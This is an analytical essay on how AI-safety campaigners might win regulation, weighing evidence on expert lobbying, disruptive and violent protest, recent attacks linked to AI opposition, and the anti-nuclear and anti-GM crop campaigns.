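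The lobbying study supports this side less than its proponents might expect. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between an issue's salience and whether policy changed (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four). But they measured media and government attention, and few of their issues were highly salient. Attention also brings out opponents. Culpepper's claim is about who gets their way on an issue, which could change even if the number of new laws did not.

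The evidence so far fits a division of labour better than it fits either view alone. Experts seem able to win new institutes, reporting duties and well-drafted rules while few voters are paying attention, especially if part of the industry agrees with them. A limit that threatens the main business of several large companies is much harder to win. The ozone treaty is weak evidence that experts could win such a limit, because the largest producer came to support the treaty.

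Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning legislators to receive a briefing from AI scientists, a poll showing how many of their constituents would change their vote over AI, both, or neither. They would then record who sponsors or votes for a bill. If the briefing alone wins votes for costly limits, campaigners should start with experts. If it works only when combined with the poll, they also need to win over voters.

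Researchers could test whether disruption reduces access to government by using Britain's published lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. They could check whether AI safety groups got fewer meetings in the months after a blockade than before, compared with groups working on other subjects. They would need to look at moderate groups separately, since officials might shut out the blockaders but become keener to talk to the moderates.

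Researchers could also test Culpepper's theory on the drafting of AI rules. They could compare the consultation draft of each rule with the final text, count the changes that companies had asked for, and see whether companies got fewer of them in months when AI was prominent in the news. If companies did equally well whether or not AI was in the news, the theory would not apply to AI rules, and campaigners would have less reason to spend money on getting the public's attention.

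## Violence and disruption

Four people blocking an office entrance are more likely to make the news than a few dozen holding placards outside. Small groups with urgent demands therefore have a reason to go beyond marches, and some AI activists have done so. Chenoweth and Stephan's findings offer them limited guidance, because the two compared campaigns that were mainly peaceful with armed ones, and most tactics a protest group in a democracy might consider fall between those categories.

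Violence against people includes assaults, shootings and threats to kill. Damage to property ranges from a broken window to arson, which can easily kill someone. Peaceful disruption includes sit-ins, blockades and hunger strikes, which may be illegal but don't involve attacking anyone. Evidence about one of these three categories may not apply to another. Many studies mix them, partly because a riot usually involves assaults, looting and blocked streets at once.

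### Which reasons for nonviolence carry over

More people will join a peaceful campaign than a violent one, and this probably matters even more in a democracy. Under a dictatorship, demonstrators risk prison however they behave. Attending a legal march in London carries almost no risk, but if the march turns violent, people could be injured or get a criminal record. Moderates would probably be the first to leave, as with the Yellow Vests.

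Losing public sympathy also hurts a policy campaign. A dictator can ignore public opinion for years, but ministers deciding whether to regulate an industry will consider what voters think of the campaigners.

The argument about winning over soldiers does not apply to policy campaigns, except perhaps in the case of an AI company's staff. A researcher who privately doubts the employer's plans may be less willing to say so soon after someone has threatened to kill colleagues. This seems likely, but it is only an inference from how soldiers behave under attack.

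Backfire is also weaker, because it depends on the authorities doing something outrageous. Viewers have little reason to change sides when police arrest people for blocking a door and release them with a citation.

Violence gives a government more reason to grant a demand, but also more reason to refuse it, because giving in after an attack encourages others to attack.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

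A peaceful movement may have to deal with violence by other people who share its cause. The *radical flank effect* is the effect of a movement's more extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. It is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if people blame the whole movement for what the extremists do. A group can be radical in its methods, its goals or its refusal to compromise. For example, a group that politely asks for a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI has a radical goal but moderate methods.

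Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* covers 106 nonviolent campaigns in the NAVCO dataset and records whether an armed group was active in the country at the same time.

| Armed group active during the campaign | Campaigns | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| One separate from the movement | 19 | 10 (53%) |
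| One that emerged from within the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Overall, campaigns with an armed group succeeded 46% of the time. If armed groups made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between campaigns with and without them about 14% of the time. After controlling for characteristics such as democracy and population, Chenoweth and Schock found no significant effect in either direction, and they caution that the sample is too small for much confidence. The result doesn't support the idea that armed groups generally help peaceful campaigns, but it doesn't establish that they do harm.

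Campaigns with and without armed groups differed most clearly in crowd size. Those with an armed group drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, after adjusting for the country's population. Since larger campaigns won more often, armed groups might reduce the chances of success by discouraging people from taking part. But some activists may take up arms because a peaceful movement has failed to attract a crowd. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledged this problem and examined four campaigns in which low turnout could not have caused the fighting. In Burma in 1988 and South Africa in the 1950s, armed groups mainly hurt the campaigns. In the Philippines in the 1980s and in South Africa's later, successful campaign, they both helped and hurt.

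Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, found conditions under which violence by a fringe may help. They studied nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006 and terrorist attacks by factions that shared the campaigns' goals. Campaigns with a hierarchy and a central leadership were more likely to win substantial gains when such attacks occurred. They suggest that a government fears the violence will spread and would rather make concessions to moderates who can restrain their followers. In Thailand in 2006, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections after a few attacks during a large peaceful campaign, citing reports that people were trying to infiltrate the campaign to cause violence. Where the moderates were weak, as in the Tamil independence movement in Sri Lanka, the armed faction displaced them and a civil war followed.

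AI campaigns don't meet these conditions. Hardly anyone expects a civil war over AI rules. PauseAI is a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva, and has no means of controlling a stranger who agrees with it. The results also give moderates no reason to encourage attacks. Belgioioso and colleagues found no case in which a mainstream organisation had organised or colluded in attacks, and they expect that doing so would normally harm a campaign more than it helped.

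All these campaigns were maximalist. Research on reform movements has mostly covered single American cases, some of which suggest a positive effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, for example, found that donations to moderate civil rights organisations grew as Black Power groups became prominent and riots broke out. But higher donations don't necessarily lead to new laws. Chenoweth and Schock note that, among Gamson's 53 American groups, less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group shared their interests.

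### Riots and American voters

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examined how black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected white opinion and presidential elections. It followed the same counties over several elections and compared those near protests with those farther away. Nearby nonviolent protest was associated with a 1.6 to 2.5% rise in the Democratic share of the vote, according to PoliSciData's summary. In 1968, violent protest probably moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Richard Nixon won that year by less than one percentage point, so violent protest may have decided the election.

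Wasow attributes the difference largely to news coverage. Peaceful protest led to coverage of civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers, whereas violence by protesters led to coverage of crime and disorder. Opinion polls showed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. During those months, television showed police dogs and fire hoses being used against demonstrators in Birmingham, Alabama. In August 1967, after riots in Newark and Detroit, about 41% named crime and disorder as the most important problem.

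Counties near riots might have been moving towards the Republicans anyway, so Wasow also used rainfall, as the Tea Party study did. Neighbouring counties share their weather, which is a weakness in both studies.

The results may also be specific to their time. The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s came near the twentieth-century peak of American racial tension and destroyed far more than recent unrest has.

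Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found the opposite effect after the Los Angeles riot of 1992. On 29 April a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist. In the violence that followed, 54 people died and more than 2,300 were injured. California had already scheduled an early June primary that included a vote on public school funding, so the timing of the vote was unrelated to the riot.

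The three researchers compared the results near the riot with those of a similar vote in June 1990. They also compared support for schools, whose pupils in Los Angeles were mostly not white, with support for universities, which voters were less likely to connect with the rioters' grievances. Support for school spending rose by more, whereas a general increase in generosity towards education should have raised support for both equally. They report in *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) that the increase was greatest close to the riot and that there was none in the rest of California. Much of the increase came from new voters, black and white, most of whom registered as Democrats.

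The comparison can't separate the effect of the riot from the effect of the acquittal that set it off. Some people may have registered because the verdict angered them, and would have done so even without a riot. The three researchers accept that they measured the combined effect of everything associated with the riot, but the change was concentrated near the violence, which suggests that the riot itself mattered.

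The two findings are compatible, because people near a riot may react differently from people who see it on television. Voters can also support a rioter's cause on one ballot and punish disorder on another. In June 1993, Los Angeles elected a Republican mayor, Richard Riordan, who had promised thousands more police officers. *How Urban Riots Influence Political Behavior*, a study of the 2011 London riots, similarly distinguishes changing one's mind about an issue from changing one's choice of candidate. It also argues that riots can draw attention to a minority's problems and bring sympathetic voters to the polls.

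Los Angeles had many unregistered residents who already shared the rioters' grievance and lived close to one another. An attack on an AI executive would not mobilise a comparable neighbourhood. A national AI law would also depend on voters far from any unrest, who are more like the people Wasow studied.

### What extreme tactics do to public support

Experiments can separate the effects of tactics from the effects of the circumstances that produce them. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which Americans learned about protests by different movements, including animal rights activists, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion. Some participants learned about protests that used moderate tactics, and others about protests that used extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme tactics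 reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five.

Largely regardless of their earlier views, participants tended to regard the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connection with the activists and then supported them less. But Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff defined an action as extreme if people saw it as harmful, highly disruptive or both, so their overall result doesn't show how much more vandalism reduces support than a peaceful blockade does.

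A real event in Barcelona produced a similar result. In 2016, street violence broke out over the eviction of a squat while a survey was under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before and after the violence began. Support for the 15-M movement, which had organised huge peaceful protests against austerity, was about 12 percentage points lower among those interviewed afterwards, though it hardly changed among the movement's core supporters.

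Losses for a radical group may still benefit a moderate one. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Every participant read the same description of a moderate group. The researchers varied the other group in the movement, giving it either moderate or radical tactics and either a moderate or a radical agenda. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. A radical agenda alone had no such effect.

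Simpson, Willer and Feinberg attribute this to contrast, since the moderate group seemed less radical beside the other. The experiments made that contrast easy to see by showing people clear descriptions of both groups together. But television viewers who see a fire and hear that AI protesters started it may never learn that there are several organisations.

Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London by climbing the gantries above it. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the week of protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support Friends of the Earth more and identify with it more strongly. Friends of the Earth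 is an older and more moderate environmental group. Overall support for it rose by roughly three percentage points, from about 50 percent.

The protesters disrupted traffic but did not attack anyone, so the result is not evidence that violence would help. There was also no comparison group, since the whole country could follow the news. The annual United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt that week, and coverage of it might have made people more aware of both groups.

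These studies measure opinion, and the effects on law and policy were mixed. In 2023 Parliament made it a crime to lock oneself to an object or another person to cause serious disruption, partly in response to such protests. In July 2024 a court jailed five activists, including Roger Hallam, for planning the M25 action. Labour came to power the same month, having promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. Just Stop Oil claimed this as a victory, but Labour had announced the policy in 2023 for reasons that included its own climate targets. Surveys of support for Friends of the Earth cannot show how much the protests contributed to that decision.

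### Hunger strikes, blockades and trials

AI activists have mostly used peaceful disruption. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Trazzi held a shorter strike outside Google DeepMind. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan 2026) reports that several technology and business publications covered the strikes but neither company responded. Six months later, Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* noted that Anthropic was still developing its models.

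Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic in late November 2026. According to Davis, in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening Outside of Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters*, the striker, Elliot Callender, wants Anthropic to stop using AI to build better AI, stop training new models, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a warning on its products. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes Callender as saying the strike might work because going more than 40 days would be "bad press" for the company. Bad press may be enough to win a small concession, but these demands would end most of Anthropic's business. Callender also asked Californians to call the governor and request a legislative session, a more achievable goal for one person's protest.

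Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI on 22 February 2025 led to a criminal trial. Protesters chained the front door and sat in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). The group hoped to have a jury consider whether AI could cause human extinction, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. The jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher in her late sixties, of all four misdemeanours. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns and sentenced her to 14 days in jail.

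Kaufmyn reported to jail in August, and the case attracted some attention abroad (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). By then Stop AI had begun demonstrating at City Hall instead. Kaufmyn said of the legislators there that "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

Stop AI has not given up blockades. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, two protests took place outside its headquarters. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes a rally at which former AI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety, called for regulation. At noon members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance, and police arrested four of them. As in Simpson's experiments, there was a moderate group and a more radical one, and they appeared at the same place within hours of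 each other. But no poll shows whether the blockade made the researchers seem more reasonable or just shifted the evening news coverage to the arrests.

In Britain, Pull the Plug has also used direct action, interrupting a technology conference and a dinner with an Nvidia executive. Formosa Deportiva reports that a clip of the conference speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, about 500 times the group's membership of roughly 300. Likes are even weaker evidence of political support than petition signatures, but the clip reached people the group's marches had not.

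Activists still disagree about whether more people should break the law. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Morgan partly attributes this caution to a wish to be taken seriously. People who want more disruption can fairly ask why someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years would rely on briefings and legal marches. But a greater danger doesn't make a blockade more effective, and a failed tactic is harder to recover from when there is little time to try another.

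### Attacks and threats

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist had allegedly made a threat. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned all violence.

Two attacks followed in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, while Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note opposing data centres. Four days later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Prosecutors say the man had warned in writing of human extinction and called for AI executives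 to be killed. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt at Altman's home or the company's offices.

The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer described a mental health crisis without "any desire to harm", according to the Associated Press article *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis of both attacks, notes that no court had yet established the allegations.

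Campaign groups distanced themselves from the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute said violence had no place in the debate over AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. It said the accused had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts the condemnation from people who work on AI with the reaction of some social media users, who joked about the attack or offered to help pay the suspect's bail.

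San Francisco police also responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records described in the Wall Street Journal report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). But researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no coordinated campaign behind the April attacks. They judged that opposition to AI remained mostly peaceful, as Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports.

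Local officials face threats as well. The Soufan Center (2026), which monitors online posts about data centres, found that threats and opposition began to surge in April and later settled at a higher level than before. Some councils then limited the meetings where peaceful opponents could speak. In Emporia, Kansas, the commission moved two meetings online and dropped public comment after threats against its leaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. In Salix, Iowa, the council postponed a vote on a one-year moratorium because of threats, then rejected the moratorium by three votes to two, though the threats may not have changed the result.

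### Whether a movement of experts has more to lose

A campaign that depends on experts might suffer more from violence than one that depends on crowds. If an attack drives away a tenth of a large movement's marchers, the next march is only a little smaller, but a campaign that relies mainly on the support of twenty well-known scientists could lose much of its influence if three of them withdrew. Scientists may have reason to withdraw because they have professional reputations to protect. Officials who can choose among a dozen groups to meet may also avoid one that journalists have connected with an attack.

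Opponents can also blame violence on warnings about AI. The April suspect allegedly feared extinction, a risk that AI researchers and company heads warned of in a statement they signed in 2023. If a company that wants weaker rules claims that such statements provoke violence, some scientists might speak more cautiously even if their estimate of the risk has not changed.

On the other hand, much of the experts' credibility comes from outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton was famous for his research long before anyone marched against AI, and officials can listen to him without meeting an activist. Attempts to discredit experts by association can also fail. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put up a billboard linking belief in global warming to Ted Kaczynski, who had killed three people with mail bombs. It took the billboard down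 within a day, and several corporate donors withdrew their support.

No study appears to have tested whether violence does more damage to movements that rely on experts than to others. The nearest evidence concerns scientists who take political positions. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a statement by a fictional climate scientist, varying how strongly it advocated action. Advocacy reduced the scientist's credibility only when the statement called for building more nuclear power plants. But recommending a policy is very different from sharing a cause with someone who attacks a house. Researchers could test the question directly by describing the same attack to officials, telling some that scientists lead the wider movement and others that it is a mass-membership group, and asking whether they would still meet its representatives.

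### When concessions followed unrest

Some of the best evidence that unrest can work comes from a revolt against a technology. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England smashed threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale, and considered this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that constituencies near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, the year before Parliament passed the Great Reform Act.

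The authorities hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia, and the Reform Act did not give most labourers the vote. Giving up threshing machines cost farmers fairly little, because they could hire unemployed men to thresh by hand, and some farmers had never wanted the expense of a machine. AI companies would lose far more by abandoning their models, and they can afford security that a farmer in 1830 could not.

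More recent examples come from the United States. Richard Fording (1997) found that, under some conditions, states spent more on welfare for poor families after black residents rioted. John Skrentny (1996) argued that the sense of crisis after riots helped persuade white leaders in business and politics to accept affirmative action. Both outcomes are policies, so they are more relevant to a reform campaign than a shift in a poll. But other studies linked unrest to higher spending on police, and a government can easily make concessions while also spending more on police.

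Such cases are weaker evidence than they look, because riots that changed nothing attract less attention. Large riots also tend to happen where many people share a serious grievance, and politicians may respond to that grievance even without a riot. Peaceful organisations are usually making similar demands at the same time, so their work could explain part of the result.

The American Fair Housing Act shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of riots from that of other causes. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 11 April 1968, a week after the assassination of Martin Luther King and soon after riots in more than a hundred cities. But the Senate had passed the bill in March, before the assassination. The riots, grief over King's death, or both may have hurried the House of Representatives into accepting it. The law also made it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot.

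More than 500 local restrictions on data centres were in place by August 2026, after months of threats and one shooting. Residents had also been filling council chambers to object, with about 500 people at one meeting in Utah. Someone could similarly present the restrictions as proof that intimidation works, even though the residents' objections may explain them. In Marshall, Michigan, the council had already passed its moratorium when police warned members of a death threat, and nobody yet knows whether the sender wanted the data centre stopped or built.

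## Campaigns against nuclear power, GM crops and AI

The council in Marshall halted one kind of building and otherwise governed as before. AI campaigners want national governments to do much the same with one kind of software. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops made similar demands for decades. They faced rich companies and, in most countries, governments that wanted the technology, so their record is a better guide to AI regulation than that of any revolution.

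Campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops won in some places and lost in others. France built almost every reactor it planned, while Denmark built none. American farmers planted GM maize and soya across the Midwest, while most European farmers planted neither. The technology was much the same everywhere, so it can't explain the difference.

### Four countries, one technology

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements had similar aims, and in the early years a similar alliance of industry and officials opposed them, so Kitschelt looked for differences in the political institutions they faced. He asked how easily outsiders could get a demand heard by parties, parliaments and officials, and how easily governments could carry out the policies they had chosen.

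| | Government carries out its policies easily | Government struggles to carry out its policies |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders get a hearing** | Sweden | United States |
| **Outsiders rarely get a hearing** | France | West Germany |

Swedish opponents of nuclear power worked largely through political parties, and Americans through licensing hearings and lawsuits. French and West German opponents more often occupied building sites and fought the police. Kitschelt noted that student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. Those students weren't protesting about reactors, so the similar pattern supports the idea that institutions shape tactics.

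Opponents of nuclear power who failed to change national policy in the United States or West Germany could still delay construction at *veto points*, stages at which one body, such as a planning board or a court, can stop a project or law. France had few veto points. After 1981 its Socialist government allowed local referendums on reactors, but regional bodies could overrule the results, and the government and the electricity company threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

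Energy supplies are a rival explanation. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* points out that countries with their own gas or oil planned small nuclear programmes and listened to critics, while countries without them planned large ones and were reluctant to cut back. But West Germany and France both imported most of their energy (58% and 75%), and the nuclear debate went very differently in the two countries. Kitschelt considered the related argument that governments protect nuclear power when their energy companies are weak. It fits France and the United States but not Sweden and West Germany, which both retreated from an all-out commitment even though their energy industries were also fairly weak.

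Researchers disagree about which countries were open to outsiders. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, scored the openness of 18 rich democracies out of 12, using six features that included federalism, referendums and the power of judges to overturn decisions. France got 1, Sweden 2, and West Germany and the United States 8 each. Sweden, which Kitschelt treated as open, is nearly as closed as France on this scale, and West Germany is as open as the United States. Kitschelt looked at whose views get heard, whereas Kolb mostly counted the points at which someone can block a decision. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared three of the same countries and judged the concept of openness too simple.

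### Which reactors were never built

Four countries are too few to separate the effect of institutions from that of their other differences. Kolb therefore calculated the share of planned reactors that never went into lasting use in all 18 countries. The Netherlands had two reactors running and planned three more but never built them, so its figure is three out of five, or 60%. Kolb stopped counting before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, so the results exclude its effects.

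| Country | Strength of movement (0–8) | Conflict among politicians (0–3) | Planned reactors not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Belgium | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 7.6% |
| West Germany | 8 | 2 | 34% |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 40% |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Denmark | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| Ireland | 5 | 3 | 100% |

France's anti-nuclear movement was one of the two strongest, but it achieved nothing by this measure. France did cancel a reactor site at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981, but the national programme shrank only slightly, and that was because of expected overcapacity. The Dutch movement was much weaker but stopped most of a small programme.

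Conflict among politicians correlates more closely with the results than the strength of the movement does. In all five countries that built every reactor they had planned, the major parties agreed on nuclear power. In all 12 countries with medium or strong conflict, some planned reactors never went into lasting use. The correlation with Kolb's percentages was 0.63 for conflict among politicians, 0.57 for public hostility to nuclear power and 0.34 for the strength of the movement. Only the first two correlations were statistically significant.

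This result is fairly weak evidence that protest had no effect. With only 18 countries, a real effect of moderate size can miss significance, and chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.34 only about 8% of the time. The measure of conflict also overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to explain. Kolb scored a country 2 if a major party attached conditions to its support or backed temporary restrictions, and a party that wants restrictions has already moved towards cancelling reactors.

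Movements may also have caused some of the conflict. In August 1978 about 15,000 people came to an anti-nuclear festival near the proposed site of Ireland's first reactor. In May 1980 the main opposition party dropped its commitment to nuclear power, and the energy minister postponed the plant the same month. If the festival helped to persuade the party, a statistical model that attributes the postponement entirely to the party understates the effect of the protest.

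A split still seems to have been close to necessary. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* argues that neither unfavourable public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change nuclear policy. In Belgium, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by about nine percentage points, yet all the major parties supported it and the country built every reactor it had planned.

Timing also mattered. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had plans for reactors but hadn't started building any when the movement appeared, and none of them ever did. A government that drops a plan gives up some studies and perhaps a site, while one that closes a working reactor writes off an investment, has to replace the electricity and faces a company with staff and customers. Opponents could often persuade a government to abandon nuclear power before it was committed, but after that they had to obstruct it.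 When Kolb removed the four countries from the analysis, the correlation between institutional openness and unbuilt reactors rose from 0.11 to 0.51.

Research into dimming sunlight also fits this pattern. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight over northern Sweden within weeks of objections from the Saami Council and environmental groups. The flight was meant to test equipment and would have released no particles, and no company depended on it. Frontier AI has hundreds of millions of users, so in this respect its opponents are closer to the French anti-nuclear campaigners of 1977 than to the Danish ones of 1976. They may have a better chance against uses of AI that nobody is selling yet.

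### Protest, courts, accidents and cost

Kolb's percentages don't distinguish reactors that utilities dropped for lack of customers from reactors that protesters stopped. To separate the causes, researchers have to look at the order of events and at cases where one cause or the other was absent.

Opponents of nuclear power went to court in both France and West Germany. West German law required every necessary precaution, in light of current science, before a reactor could get a licence, which gave judges a safety standard to apply. A lawsuit against a permit also suspended work automatically, unless the licensing authority declared the plant urgent. In 1975 a court in Freiburg rejected such a declaration for a reactor at Wyhl, and in 1977 courts ordered work to stop at four more sites. France had no nuclear energy law, only regulations and decrees, so opponents could challenge little except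 procedure. They sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and almost always lost. A higher court overturned one of their few victories within months.

*Political Frames and Legal Activity*, a comparison of anti-nuclear lawsuits that first appeared in 1998, concludes that only in West Germany did litigation become critical to changing national policy, although Americans also sued a great deal. Even there, opponents rarely won outright. Kitschelt found no case in either country in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. (West German judges later invalidated one permit, at Mülheim-Kärlich.)

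Lawsuits worked mainly by causing delay. Licensing officials began to deal with every conceivable objection in advance, so permits took far longer. One estimate put the cost of West German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, against 6.1 without court delays and changing safety rules. The estimate appeared in a nuclear industry magazine, whose readers had reason to blame the courts, but delay plausibly did raise costs, because a half-built reactor earns nothing while interest accumulates. Delay also gave utilities time to notice that, after the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast.

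Slow demand could have stopped many reactors without any protest. American utilities ordered about 40 in 1973 but only four in 1975, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania can't explain the collapse. Some scholars conclude that economics killed American nuclear power and that the movement takes undeserved credit. Kolb replies that opponents had helped make reactors expensive.

France is a useful test of both views. It went through the same oil crisis, and its planners also overestimated demand, but its state-owned utility kept building reactors until the country had more capacity than it needed. Weak demand stopped reactors mainly where companies had to bear the loss. The American movement probably sped up cancellations that many utilities would have made anyway, but nobody has established by how much.

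Disruption also had different effects in France and West Germany. In July 1977, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched on the French reactor site at Creys-Malville. The march turned violent, and the movement never fully recovered. West German protesters fought the police at Brokdorf in late 1976, but as a result nuclear power became a leading national issue, and branches of both governing parties turned against it. The authorities issued no licences for new reactors between July 1977 and July 1982. Voting rules probably help explain the difference. Under proportional representation, a small Green vote could change who governed a German state, while a similar vote in France posed no threat to other parties.

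Governments sometimes halted nuclear plans without an accident, as in 1976, when Denmark's prime minister put nuclear power on hold after polls showed strong opposition. But an accident can give more institutions the power to block a plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, American regulators required an evacuation plan for the area around each reactor. Protesters had failed to stop construction of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, but the new rule gave Suffolk County leverage. In 1983 the county decided that the area around the nearly finished plant could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

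Accidents have also led to very different decisions. After Fukushima in 2011, Angela Merkel's government reversed its recent decision to extend the life of Germany's reactors, and the last three closed in April 2023. France kept its reactors. Germany had long-established anti-nuclear groups and a Green party that was about to win a state election.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Activists had questioned genetic engineering for more than a decade before most Europeans heard of it. The German Greens and environmental groups in Britain lobbied for regulation in the 1980s. The European Community adopted its first common rules in 1990. Companies could reasonably think they had won, since the rules allowed them to apply for approval.

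Public opinion changed quickly from 1996. In March the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Ships carrying GM soya began to arrive from the United States later that year, and Greenpeace tried to block some of them. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In August 1998 a researcher said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, a claim that other scientists soon disputed.

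Organisers call such moments *trigger events* because they are widely publicised and make many people see a problem at once. These events made people doubt official reassurance about food and feel uneasy about tampering with nature, and activists had an explanation ready. None of the events showed that GM food had hurt anyone, and neither mad cow disease nor Dolly involved GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

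Governments and shops then reacted to each other. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in 1997 although the European Union had approved it. The British supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by spring 1999 its larger rivals and several food manufacturers had followed. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision.

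The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004. This is called a *de facto* moratorium because no law halted approvals. Stricter rules on labelling and tracing followed. The effect has lasted far longer than the moratorium. European farmers plant roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But Europe still imports GM soya for animal feed, even though supermarkets removed it from ready meals.

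The retailers' decision came after the first national bans, so it can't have started the change in policy. It probably made the change harder to reverse, because a minister could no longer claim that shoppers wanted GM food. Activists also destroyed experimental crops, often secretly, and field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The destruction explains only part of that fall, because companies would have cut back anyway once they could not expect permission to sell the crops.

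Campaigners won all this even though most expert opinion was against them. Major scientific bodies have concluded that approved GM foods are no riskier to eat than conventional ones. Ministers ignored the experts for years, which counts against the view that experts decide technical regulation. Mad cow disease probably explains much of this, since it had discredited official advice on food just before ministers needed the public to accept such advice on GM. The case also shows that a campaign can get a technology restricted without being right about the danger.

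### Which of these causes AI campaigns share

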